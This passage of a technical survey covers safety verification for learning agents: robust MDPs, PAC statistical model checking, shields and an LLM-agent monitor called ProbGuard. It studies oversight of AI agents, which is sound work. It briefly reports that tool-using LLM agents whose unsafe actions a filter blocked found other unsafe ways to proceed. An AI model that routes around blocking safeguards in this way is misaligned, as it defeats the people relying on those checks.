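This figure is correct for a large fleet in which each robot has its own corridor and the corridors' collision probabilities follow the prior. About 9% of the robots would then have two collisions. The figure is not a guarantee for any particular corridor. If p = 0.2, the robot's probability of two collisions is 0.217. About 28% of the prior's weight lies on values of p for which this probability exceeds the limit of 0.15, even though the average probability is well below it. A guarantee for the actual corridor has to hold for the worst p that the designer cannot rule out.

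The average also depends on the designer's prior, which can differ from the belief the robot acts on. Suppose the designer is more pessimistic and uses a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8, so that p is 0.2 on average. The robot's rule stays the same, but the chain now uses (2 + f)/(10 + n) as the probability of a collision, and the answer rises to 0.162.

### The best learner and the safest learner

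The corridor robot always takes the corridor that looks better at the moment. A policy that solves the Bellman equation also accounts for what the agent might learn. Suppose again that a clean short trip earns 1, a collision earns 0 and a slow trip earns 0.85, now without discounting. After a first collision on trip 3, a short trip earns 11/13 ≈ 0.846 on average, slightly less than a slow one, so the corridor robot makes seven slow trips and earns 5.95. A robot that tries the short corridor once more, and keeps using it if that trip is clean, earns about 5.98 on average.

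The second robot's gain of 0.03 comes with a 61% probability of another collision, compared with zero for the corridor robot. Being Bayes-optimal for a reward, like having low regret, is therefore no evidence of safety.

Finding the best learner is also much harder than checking a given one. Safra and Tennenholtz show this for a simplified problem in *On Planning while Learning*. The environment is deterministic and is one of a given set, and the agent needs a plan that reaches the goal in every environment in the set. Deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-hard, even when the states and environments are few enough to list. When the states or environments are too numerous to list, the problem can be PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe to be harder still.

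Their proof turns a logical formula into a set of environments. The agent first chooses "true" or "false" for each variable. Then, for each clause, it must name values that would make the clause true, and some possible environment traps it if it contradicts one of its earlier choices. So a plan that always succeeds exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The same argument applies to Bayes-adaptive MDPs, because a prior can give equal weight to each environment in the set, and the requirement can be to reach the goal with probability 1.

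Checking a given plan takes polynomial time in this setting, because the plan produces exactly one history in each deterministic environment and the checker follows these histories one by one. With random transitions, this method may no longer take polynomial time, since a single environment can produce exponentially many histories.

### Planning for temporal-logic requirements

Exact solutions are intractable for most problems, so researchers approximate them by sampling. BAMCP, an algorithm by Guez and colleagues, plans from the agent's current state by building a tree of possible futures. It simulates each future in an environment sampled from the current belief, which avoids updating the belief at every step. To save time, it samples only the transition probabilities that the simulation needs. On a benchmark called Grid10, the agent collected an average reward of 32.7 with up to a second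 of planning per step, compared with 21.8 for the next best method. The estimated values converge to nearly optimal ones as the number of simulations grows, but the algorithm gives no bound on the error of a search that stops after a second.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) extends this approach to LTL formulas. Each state in the model combines the environment state, the belief, and the state of an automaton that tracks progress on the formula. The algorithm creates these combined states only when the search reaches them, and abandons a simulated future as soon as the automaton shows that the formula can no longer be satisfied. For continuous environments, the belief assigns a weight to each of several neural networks that predict the next state.

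They compared the method with a version that learns without a model. Four of the tasks were on a slippery grid with 100 squares, and two involved balancing a pole on a cart. On the grid task of visiting two places in order while avoiding an unsafe area, the method satisfied the formula in 99.4% of test runs after 75 training episodes, and the model-free version did so in 96.8% after 125. Both methods reached the maximum score on the pole tasks, but the model-free version needed 220 and 250 episodes, compared with 160 and 180 for the new method.

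On a task with three places to visit in order, the version of BAMCP that tracks the formula during the search succeeded in 99.8% of the test runs, compared with 7.8% for ordinary BAMCP. Without intermediate rewards for each step of the task, the agent's success rate after 75 episodes was only 5.7%, and training took 175 episodes to converge.

These percentages are averages over test runs, so they are evidence about the trained agent, not a computed guarantee. Safety during training was much worse. Hau and Abate tried a cautious variant that uses the learned model to predict whether the next action is too likely to lead to an unsafe state. If so, it takes the second-best action instead, without checking whether that action is safer. Over 40 training episodes on the task with the unsafe area, this reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7. An episode ends when the agent violates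 the formula, so even the cautious agent failed in almost half of its training episodes. Failures were most frequent at the start, with about eight in the first ten episodes, when the agent had little data to predict what was unsafe.

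## Learning the model from data and allowing for its error

If the collision probability p is unknown, data can at least rule out some values. The usual procedure is to count what happened on past trips, turn the counts into a range for each unknown probability, and compute the worst result those ranges allow.

### From counts to ranges

Suppose k of N trips through the short corridor ended in a collision, so the natural estimate of p is k/N. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the number of simulated runs in statistical model checking, also limits the error of this estimate. With confidence 1 − γ, the true p is within

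ε = √( ln(2/γ) / (2N) )

of k/N. To know p within 0.05 at 99% confidence, the designer needs 1,060 short trips. If p = 0.1, about 106 of them end in a collision, so it is best to collect the data somewhere collisions do little harm.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any quantity between 0 and 1, but for yes-or-no outcomes it gives a wider interval than necessary. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommends intervals made for such outcomes, including the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every p under which a count as extreme as the observed one would not be too unlikely. After 1,060 trips with 106 collisions, Hoeffding's inequality gives the range 0.05 to 0.15, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.078 to 0.126.

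Meggendorfer and colleagues also save samples by using the structure of the model. If an action has only two outcomes, one estimate is enough for both. Some probabilities do not affect the requirement, such as those inside a region where the agent can always get from any state to any other. All their improvements together reduce the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

When a model has many unknown probabilities, all the ranges have to be right at once. The standard solution is to divide the permitted error rate among them. A grid with 100 squares, four actions and three possible results per action has 1,200 probabilities, so each gets an error rate of 0.01/1,200. Because the error rate enters the formula through a logarithm, the number of samples needed for each action in each square rises only from 1,060 to 2,478. But there are 400 combinations of square and action, so the agent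 needs almost a million samples in total.

Knowing which transition probabilities are equal helps when estimating them from data. In the Markov chain that combines the corridor robot with its environment, p appears in 16 different states, some of which the robot rarely reaches. Estimating p separately in each state would waste most of the data. Parameter tying instead pools the counts from all transitions known to have the same probability.

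A learner's own records can be misleading, because what it has seen affects how much more data it collects. The corridor robot stops using the short corridor after an early collision, so a robot that collides on its first trip keeps an observed collision rate of 100%. If p = 0.1 and many such robots each make ten trips, the average of their individual rates is about 0.23. Dividing the fleet's total collisions by its total short trips removes this bias. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that N was fixed in advance, but the robot decides when to stop.

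### Robust value iteration

Replacing each unknown probability with its range turns an MDP into an interval MDP. This is a common type of uncertain MDP, also called a robust MDP. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game. The agent chooses an action, and then an adversary called "nature" chooses the probabilities from the set 𝒫(s, a) of distributions that the ranges allow. To find the highest probability of reaching a goal that the agent can guarantee, robust value iteration adds nature's choice to the ordinary update:

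x<sub>k+1</sub>(s) = max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>P ∈ 𝒫(s, a)</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′) · x<sub>k</sub>(s′)

As before, goal states keep the value 1 and all others start at 0.

Nature's best choice is easy to compute in an interval MDP. Suppose an action can lead to the goal, back to the start or into a hazard, and that these currently have the values 1, 0.6 and 0. Their probabilities lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.05 to 0.2. Nature first gives each outcome its lowest probability. These add up to 0.65, and nature distributes the remaining 0.35 starting with the worst outcome. The hazard's probability rises by 0.15 to its maximum of 0.2, the start's rises by the other 0.2 to 0.3, and the goal's stays at 0.5. The action is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68.

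To bound the probability of an accident under every policy, we maximise it over both the agent's choices and the transition probabilities within their ranges. If the model already contains the agent's learning rule, we maximise over the transition probabilities alone. In either case, if we have 99% confidence that all the ranges contain the true probabilities, the bound also holds with 99% confidence. PRISM includes robust value iteration, which can compute these bounds.

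### PAC statistical model checking

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) uses such estimates to check an MDP that a program can only sample. In the "black-box" setting, the program is given the available actions, which it can try, and a lower bound on the smallest transition probability. In the "grey-box" setting, it is also given the number of possible next states for each action.

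Their algorithm alternates between simulating runs and computing lower and upper bounds on the best probability of reaching the goal. For each observed transition, it subtracts Hoeffding's margin from the observed frequency. This leaves some probability unassigned, which could lead to any state. In the black-box setting, the algorithm therefore assumes that all of it leads to failure for the lower bound and to the goal for the upper bound.

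In one small example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. The program has tried it five times and reached the dead end four times. With an error rate of 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. This lowers the upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal to 0.68. An earlier algorithm would have needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> steps before its first update.

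The algorithm must also recognise when a run can never reach the goal. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/3, the chance of missing a way out in six attempts is at most (2/3)<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.09. A much smaller minimum probability requires far more attempts. The algorithm also recomputes its bounds several times, and each computation can produce an error. It allots half the total error rate to the first computation, a quarter to the second, and so on, so a user can stop it at any point and still have a valid interval.

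Ashok and colleagues ran the program for 30 minutes on each of eleven MDPs from a standard benchmark set. In the grey-box setting, the final interval was less than 0.01 wide on all eleven. In the black-box setting, the widths ranged from 0.0017 to 1, and an interval of width 1 gives no information about the answer. The program evidently needs much less data when it is given the possible transitions.

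If the "goal" is an accident, the upper end of such an interval applies to every policy, including one that learns. Its weakness, like that of the 0.264 bound for the corridors, is that it also applies to much more reckless robots. The sampling is also unsafe, because the program has to be free to try dangerous actions.

### Unknown but fixed

To get a figure for a particular learner, the designer can put the ranges into the Markov chain that includes the learner's memory. Suppose 471 trips through the short corridor produced 59 collisions. Hoeffding's inequality then puts p between about 0.05 and 0.2 with 99% confidence.

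If p has one fixed value in this range, the formula for the corridor robot gives the highest probability of two collisions at p = 0.2, where it is 0.217. Robust value iteration gives 0.363. The difference arises because it lets nature choose a new p in every state, and the robot is in a new state before every trip. Nature does best by choosing 0.05 for the first three trips and 0.2 for the other seven. The low risk makes it likely that the robot gets through the first three trips without a collision, after which a single collision no longer makes it switch corridors. The probability is

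0.95<sup>3</sup> × (1 − 0.8<sup>7</sup> − 7 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 0.857 × 0.423 ≈ 0.363

Under both kinds of uncertainty, the worst case for a robot that always takes the short corridor is p = 0.2 on every trip, which gives a 0.624 probability of two or more collisions. Misleading early results can harm only an agent that reacts to its experience.

In their survey, Suilen and colleagues call the two cases static and dynamic uncertainty. They cite a theorem that both cases lead to the same optimal value under two conditions. The agent and nature must both choose based only on the current state, and the ranges for different state-action pairs must be independent (rectangularity). A learner breaks one condition or the other. If the robot returns to the same state before every trip, its choice depends on its history, which breaks the first. If its counts are part of the state, its choice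 depends only on the state, but the same p appears in 16 states, which breaks the second.

Allowing p to change on every trip also makes learning pointless. Twenty clean trips are no evidence about the next one if nature can again choose any value in the range. This is why memoryless policies are enough for the best worst-case result in an interval MDP. The survey contrasts this with a multi-environment MDP, in which nature chooses one environment from a finite list at the start and keeps it. The best policy then generally needs memory, because the agent can gradually find out which environment it is in.

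The extra caution can decide whether verification succeeds. The robot's limit is a probability of 0.15:

| Data and method | Range for p | Worst result, p fixed | Worst result, p can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 471 trips, 59 collisions, Hoeffding | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.217 | 0.363 |
| 1,060 trips, 106 collisions, Hoeffding | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.174 | 0.243 |
| 1,060 trips, 106 collisions, Clopper–Pearson | 0.078 to 0.126 | 0.145 | 0.170 |

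The robot passes only if the designer uses the tighter interval and assumes that p is fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a loose floor tile but much less so for pedestrians, who may be few in the morning and many at noon. If p can change on every trip, 0.363 is the correct answer for the widest range.

When p is fixed, checking only the two ends of its range is not enough for this robot. If p could be anything from 0.05 to 0.4, the probability of two collisions would be 0.038 at the lower end and 0.182 at the upper end, but it would peak at about 0.235 for p near 0.265. At higher values of p, an early collision becomes so likely that the robot usually switches to the slow corridor in time.

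A safe way to cover the whole range is to cut it into pieces and run the standard robust method on each. Within a piece, p can still change, but only slightly. With three equal pieces between 0.05 and 0.2, the largest bound is 0.260 instead of 0.363. With fifteen pieces it is 0.225, close to the true 0.217. The number of pieces grows quickly with several unknown probabilities, since every combination needs its own check.

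### Unknowns that affect many transitions

One unknown quantity often affects many transition probabilities without making them equal. Parker's example is an underwater vehicle in unknown currents. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) starts from a model in which the designer knows how each transition probability depends on a few shared parameters but not the parameters' values. The paper's example is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. The probability that a message gets through is a weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities, with weights that depend on the rover's position.

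Suppose the data put the first reliability between 0.8 and 0.9 and the second between 0.6 and 0.7. At a place where both channels have equal weight, the probability must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there. Ordinary interval learning would allow anything from 0 to 1 there. If measurements at that place gave a range of 0.85 to 0.95, no pair of reliabilities would fit, which would be evidence that the assumed formula is wrong.

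Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general when nature must use the same parameters everywhere. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore let nature choose them separately for each state-action pair, which is much faster and still gives a valid bound. They added the method to PRISM and tested it on models with up to 1.7 million states, where it gave substantially tighter estimates than interval learning. It does not solve the corridor robot's problem, because that model has only one parameter, p, and choosing it separately in each state gives 0.363 again.

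### Learning while the environment changes

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, combine data collection and robust policies in a loop. The designer has to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, so every unknown probability starts with a range from just above 0 to just below 1. The loop then repeats these steps:

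1. Compute the policy with the best worst-case result, and what it guarantees.
2. If the guarantee is not good enough, explore with an optimistic policy, the one that would be best if all the unknown probabilities were as favourable as their ranges allow.
3. Update the ranges with the new data.

The user can stop at any time and take the latest robust policy.

The ranges can come from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a PAC guarantee. (The paper's formula divides the width of the intervals among the transitions. It is the error rate that has to be divided, and the formula as printed makes the intervals too narrow.) The alternative is a linearly updating interval. After N new trips with k collisions, each end of the old range moves according to

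new end = (n × old end + k) / (n + N)

Here n is the strength of the old range, roughly the number of trips it counts as. Each range has two strengths. The update uses the larger one if the new data agree with the old range and the smaller one if they conflict, so that conflicting data count for more. Both strengths then increase by N.

With the paper's initial strengths of 5 and 10, 1,000 trips with 100 collisions give a range for p of 0.099 to 0.109, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.049 to 0.151. The narrower range is unreliable because its width shrinks as 1/N, while the error of the estimate shrinks only as 1/√N. If p = 0.1, a range computed this way from 1,000 trips contains p only about 40% of the time. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that linearly updating intervals therefore rule out PAC guarantees.

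Their advantage shows when the environment changes. Suppose the corridor becomes busier after those 1,000 trips and p rises to 0.3. The next 100 trips bring 30 collisions. For all 1,100 trips, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range from 0.07 to 0.17, supposedly with 99% confidence. The current p is far outside this range because the inequality assumes that p was the same on every trip.

The linearly updating interval also reacts slowly at first, because its smaller strength is 1,005 after 1,000 trips. After the first 100 trips in the busier corridor, its upper end has moved only from 0.109 to 0.126. Suilen and colleagues solve this by capping the strengths. With a cap of 50 on the smaller one, the upper end moves to 0.236 after the same 100 trips, and to 0.279 after 100 more with the same collision rate. That is close to the new value but still too low, so a policy that relies on it would be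 too optimistic about the corridor.

They tested the method on six benchmark problems, with 100 repetitions each. In all six, linearly updating intervals were the first to lead to an optimal policy. In one problem, the agent must get through a chain of 30 states, and any failure sends it back to the start. With both kinds of interval, the agent chose wrong actions after about five runs and recovered within about 100. UCRL2, an established RL algorithm that also uses intervals, made a similar mistake after about 1,000 runs and recovered at about run 100,000. Policies based on single estimates instead of ranges often did worse than their own models predicted.

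In a further experiment, they swapped the transition probabilities of the chain after 100 to 100,000 runs, so that the best action became the worst. Only the linearly updating intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the change, and these intervals adapted faster with a lower cap. They left out the PAC intervals because the PAC guarantee is meaningless when the probabilities change.

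So the designer has to choose between an estimate whose guarantee requires a fixed environment and one that follows a changing environment but has no guarantee. The designer could discard old data and apply Hoeffding's inequality to recent trips alone, but this would restore the guarantee only if p had stayed constant over those trips, and the range would be wider because there are fewer of them.

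### Fitting a chain to the agent's own behavior

The methods so far estimate the environment. Another approach treats the agent as the unknown and fits a Markov chain to records of what it does. This is attractive for agents based on large language models, because nobody can write down their decision rule in a modelling language.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts the transitions between states in recorded runs, or traces, and adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that a rare event does not get probability 0 because no trace contains it.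 PRISM then computes the probability of staying safe from each state. While the agent is working, the monitor intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ.

They tested it on household tasks with an agent that uses GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe behavior | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Add a warning to the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
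| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The warning led to less unsafe behavior and more completed tasks than stopping the agent at θ = 0.5. The monitor also gave a warning in all seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a violation. With θ = 0.3, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, and there were no false alarms. With θ = 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

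These results show that the monitor can be useful, but they come with no guarantee. Wang and colleagues used 30 traces per task or scenario. Their analysis requires between 530 and 100,000 traces for the household tasks to get within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence. For driving, where they accept a weaker guarantee, it requires between 185 and 1,016. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 traces determine a single probability only to within about 0.25 with 95% confidence. The researchers acknowledge the gap and say they aimed to test the monitor with a realistic amount of data.

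More traces would not solve every problem, because the guarantee covers only sampling error and assumes that the chosen states contain everything relevant to what happens next. Wang and colleagues name this assumption as a main threat to their results, and it is a serious one for an agent that learns.

For example, suppose p = 0.1 and an engineer who does not know the corridor robot's rule fits a chain to unlimited traces of new robots. The chain's states record only the number of collisions so far. In these traces, a robot with one collision has another on about 3.3% of its trips. This figure is an average over robots that still use the short corridor and robots that have stopped using it. Over ten trips, the fitted chain gives a probability of 0.105 for two collisions, close to the true value of 0.109.

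The prediction for an individual robot can still be far off. Suppose two robots are about to start their fifth trip, and the first collided on trip 3 and the second on trip 4. The fitted chain gives each a 0.18 probability of a second collision, but the true probabilities are 0 for the first and 0.47 for the second. A monitor based on this chain would warn about either both robots or neither.

The fitted chain also goes out of date as the robot gains experience. A robot that has finished ten clean trips and keeps its counts for the next ten will not react to a first collision. Its probability of two collisions in the second ten trips is 0.264, about two and a half times the chain's figure. ProbGuard has the same limitation, because it collects its traces before deployment and does not update them afterwards. The paper lists online updates as future work.

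The monitor's interventions can change the agent's behavior too. Traces of an unmonitored agent do not show how it responds to a warning in its prompt. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of tool-using agents in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. An agent that learns from being blocked could get better at finding them.

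Refitting the chain after every update would help only if enough traces arrive before the next update. A service as busy as Cursor Tab would collect 185 traces in a fraction of a second. A household robot that does a few tasks a day would need weeks or months. In both cases, the new chain describes the agent as it was when the traces were recorded and contains no information about how the agent will change.

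If the learning rule is available, it is better to write it into the model and estimate only the environment, as with the corridor robot. The engineer can then use the counts to predict how the robot will behave after a collision it has not yet had. If an agent's memory is too large to include, a compromise is to add a few facts about what the agent has learned to the states of the fitted chain. For the corridor robot, recording whether a first collision came before the fourth trip would be enough for the chain to give the correct probabilities of 0 and 0.47, but the engineer would have to know or guess that this is the fact to record.

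## Restricting actions during learning

A designer can also guarantee safety without modelling the learner, by restricting which actions it may take. A component called a shield blocks some of the actions in each state. The remaining actions form a smaller MDP, and a requirement that holds for all policies in this MDP holds for every learning rule, however much memory the learner has.

For the corridor robot, it is enough for the shield to block the short corridor after one collision. This makes a second collision impossible for any learner and any p, even if p changes on every trip.

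The cost is that the robot makes fewer short trips. At p = 0.1, it makes 7.60 of them on average without the shield. With the shield, it takes the short corridor on a given trip only if all earlier trips were clean, so the average falls to

1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>9</sup> ≈ 6.51

If a short trip earns 0.9 on average and a slow one 0.85, as in the regret example, the shield lowers the robot's total reward over the ten trips by about 0.05.

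### How to build a shield

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present Tempestpy, a Python library that computes shields with a tool built on Storm. The user and the program go through four steps:

1. Model the part of the environment that matters for safety. For the corridors, this is the number of trips and collisions, but not the rewards or anything the robot has learned.
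2. State the safety property and a threshold δ. For example, the query Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ] with δ = 0.05 concerns unsafe states within the next 15 steps.
3. Compute the risk of each action in each state.
4. Allow the actions whose risk is at most δ. If a state has no such action, allow only the least risky ones.

For a property that covers the next h steps, the risk is

risk(s, a) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s, a, s′) · P<sub>min</sub>(s′, h − 1)

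where P<sub>min</sub>(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability, under any policy, of reaching an unsafe state from s′ within h − 1 steps. The risk of an action therefore assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. If the environment contains other agents, the model can be a stochastic game in which they do their worst.

The program computes the risks once, before training. During training, a user-supplied function translates each observation into a state of the safety model. A pre-shield then gives the learner a list of allowed actions. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces its choice if the action is too risky.

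Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on two small grids, with five runs per setting. On the first grid, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. On the second grid, the agent must avoid an adversary. With a threshold of 0, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively. Tempestpy must list every state of the safety model, so it currently works only for small models.

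### What a threshold guarantees

An absolute shield, such as the corridor rule, ensures that the agent never reaches a bad state. To compute one, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that absolute shields also interfere as little as possible, since they never block an agent that is already perfectly safe. But they treat a tiny risk like a large one. If a collision happened in the slow corridor once in a million trips, no shield could rule out a second collision after a first.

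A probabilistic shield tolerates some risk, usually through a threshold like δ, but δ does not limit the probability of an accident. Suppose the corridor robot's probability of two collisions must not exceed 0.15, and its designer sets δ = 0.15. After one collision, another short trip has a risk of only 0.1, because the robot could take the slow corridor from then on. The shield therefore allows the trip, and if that trip causes no collision, it allows the next one for the same reason. It never blocks anything, so the highest probability of two collisions is still 0.264. If δ is below 0.1, the shield blocks every short trip after the first collision and the probability is 0, and no value of δ gives a probability between 0 and 0.264.

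The threshold guarantees that after each allowed action, the agent still has some way to continue that keeps the risk within δ, but not that the agent will take it. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the threshold, but for thresholds above 0 this is true only of single decisions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) notes that over an unlimited future, the probability of an eventual violation is often 1, whatever the agent does. Designers therefore limit how far ahead the shield looks, which can hide more distant risks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that has to choose between two roads, each 100 steps long. One road is safe, and the other earns more but carries a risk at each step. With a lookahead of 75 steps or less, the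 trained agent took the risky road and had accidents in 40.1% of episodes. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and had none.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the total probability of an accident and avoid interfering with every safe policy. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and an action that always causes an accident, and the limit is 0.5. An agent that chooses the dangerous action in only one of the rooms, whether left or right, is within the limit. A shield that never interferes with such agents has to allow the dangerous action in both rooms. It therefore also allows an agent that chooses the dangerous action in both, whose accident probability is 1. Each run includes only one room, so the shield cannot distinguish this agent from the safe ones.

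A safe probabilistic shield therefore has to block some safe policies, and it often needs memory. For the corridors, it could apply the corridor robot's own rule to other learners, allowing short trips after a collision only if that collision came on the fourth short trip or later. At p = 0.1, the worst learner takes the short corridor whenever it can and has two collisions with probability 0.109. It averages 7.60 short trips, compared with 6.51 under the absolute shield. However, this shield is valid only if p is known.

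Heck and colleagues also build such shields automatically while the agent is running. Their online shield initially allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the choices that the agent proposed, one at a time, and keeps each addition only if the worst policy it now allows is still within the limit. In one test, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479:

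| Limit | Threshold shield | Online shield | Choices the online shield allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.479 | 0.010 | 79% |
| 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.047 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.479 | 0.062 | 87% |

The threshold shield had no effect here, and an absolute shield allowed 77% of the choices. The online shield must not change during an episode, because it could then allow the dangerous action in whichever room the agent entered.

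The limit also applies to each episode separately. If the requirement covers the whole learning period, the model has to cover it too.

### Shields for continuous systems

As with the pendulum, a program cannot list every state of a car, so Fulton and Platzer use a proof instead in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, starts from differential equations for the car's motion and a set of permitted actions for each state. In their cruise control example, the car may always drop back from the car in front, but it may close the gap only if it has enough room. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks that these actions can never lead to a crash in the model.

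The method derives two monitors from the proof. The controller monitor checks whether an action is permitted, and the model monitor checks whether the car's last movement agreed with the equations. If it did, the agent must choose a permitted action; otherwise it may choose any action, since the proof no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the equations are accurate, every state the agent reaches is safe, whatever its learning algorithm.

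They trained a cruise controller with Q-learning for 100,000 steps and tested it from 12,848 starting states:

| | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The crashes disappeared, as the theorem predicts. Fulton and Platzer write that their controller also fell behind less often, but by their own figures it did so more than five times as often. It followed the other car steadily from only 4% of the starting states, so it was not yet useful.

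In another test, a random error moved the cars closer together in 5% of steps. The controller crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary Q-learning. When the errors occurred in half of all steps, it crashed from 41 starting states, or from 34 if it was rewarded for returning to situations that the model describes. These results are good, but the safety theorem does not cover them because the equations do not allow for such errors.

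The permitted actions in this method stay the same however much the agent learns, so the restrictions can be stricter than necessary. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents Revel, a method that updates the shield during learning. Revel combines a neural network with a simple backup controller. A verifier finds a region that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the backup controller never leaves, even in the worst case. The agent takes the network's action if every state it could lead to is inside the region, and the backup controller's action otherwise.

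The agent therefore stays inside the region whatever weights the network has, so Revel does not need to verify the network. Verifying it during learning would be impractical, since existing tools could not verify a single network from the benchmarks within half an hour. After a period of training, Revel fits a new backup controller, made of a few linear rules, to imitate the network. It accepts the new controller only with a proof that the controller is safe.

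Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten control problems. Two RL algorithms without its guarantee each broke the safety rules on eight of them. On a noisy road, for example, they averaged 1,130 and 8,526 violations per run. Revel's policies were also better than those learned with a fixed shield on four of the ten problems. But Revel spent most of its time on the proofs. On one problem, updating the shield took about seven hours in total, while training the network took 16 minutes.

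### When the safety model is wrong

The main objection to shields is that they need a correct safety model before learning starts. In Revel, for instance, Anderson and colleagues built each worst-case model by hand, and they name the fixed model as a limitation. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) likewise say in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that if the equations behind a proof are wrong, the limits on the agent's actions are wrong too.

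A shield based on a wrong assumption can even do harm. Suppose the shield treats the slow corridor as free of collisions, but the collision probability there is 0.2, twice that of the short one. The shield then sends the robot into the more dangerous corridor after its first collision. For a robot that otherwise always takes the short corridor, this raises the probability of two or more collisions from 0.264 to 0.41.

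One reply is to build the shield from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sampled transitions to learn an uncertain MDP with a PAC guarantee, then computes a shield that accounts for every model in the set. In the corridor example, suppose the data give a range of 0.05 to 0.15 for p. To meet the limit of 0.15, a shield that permits short trips after a late first collision must now block them if that collision came on any of the first four short trips, instead of the first three. If p can also change from trip to trip, the shield must block them after a first collision on any of the first five. More data would narrow the range and allow a less strict shield, but the agent has no shield while the initial data are being collected.

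Brorholt and colleagues instead start shielding at once and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes from what the agent has seen. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. In one of their five test environments, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well. The final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 3.9% with the adaptive shield, and 4.5% with a shield computed from the true probabilities. However, the adaptive shield was much more restrictive than the shield computed from the true probabilities, and its average reward was 8.27 compared with 19.86. By default, it used linearly updating intervals, which have no PAC guarantee.

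Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replace the single safety model with a list of theories about the environment. Each theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as data come in. A program goes through the theories from most to least likely and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more likely ones. The bound on an action's probability of harm is the highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

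If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the program never drops the true theory. The bound then holds at every step, even though the agent's changing policy affects what data it collects.

For example, suppose three theories put p at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and start out equally likely. 95% confidence requires α below 0.0167, so this example uses 0.016. After 20 clean short trips, the theories have probabilities of about 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02. Averaging over them gives a collision probability of 0.066 for the next short trip, but the bound is still 0.2. After 23 clean trips, the program drops the most pessimistic theory and the bound falls to 0.1.

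This result still requires the true theory to be on the list, and long lists make the bound very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a problem with ten actions in which too high a reward causes an explosion. They used 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the rewards, so 95% confidence would require α below 0.00005. With α close to 0, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. Bengio and colleagues describe excessive caution as an open problem.

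The safeguard also applies its threshold to each action separately, so the risk adds up over many actions. With a threshold of 0.1, explosions were still frequent even when the safeguard used the true theory.

### What blocking does to learning

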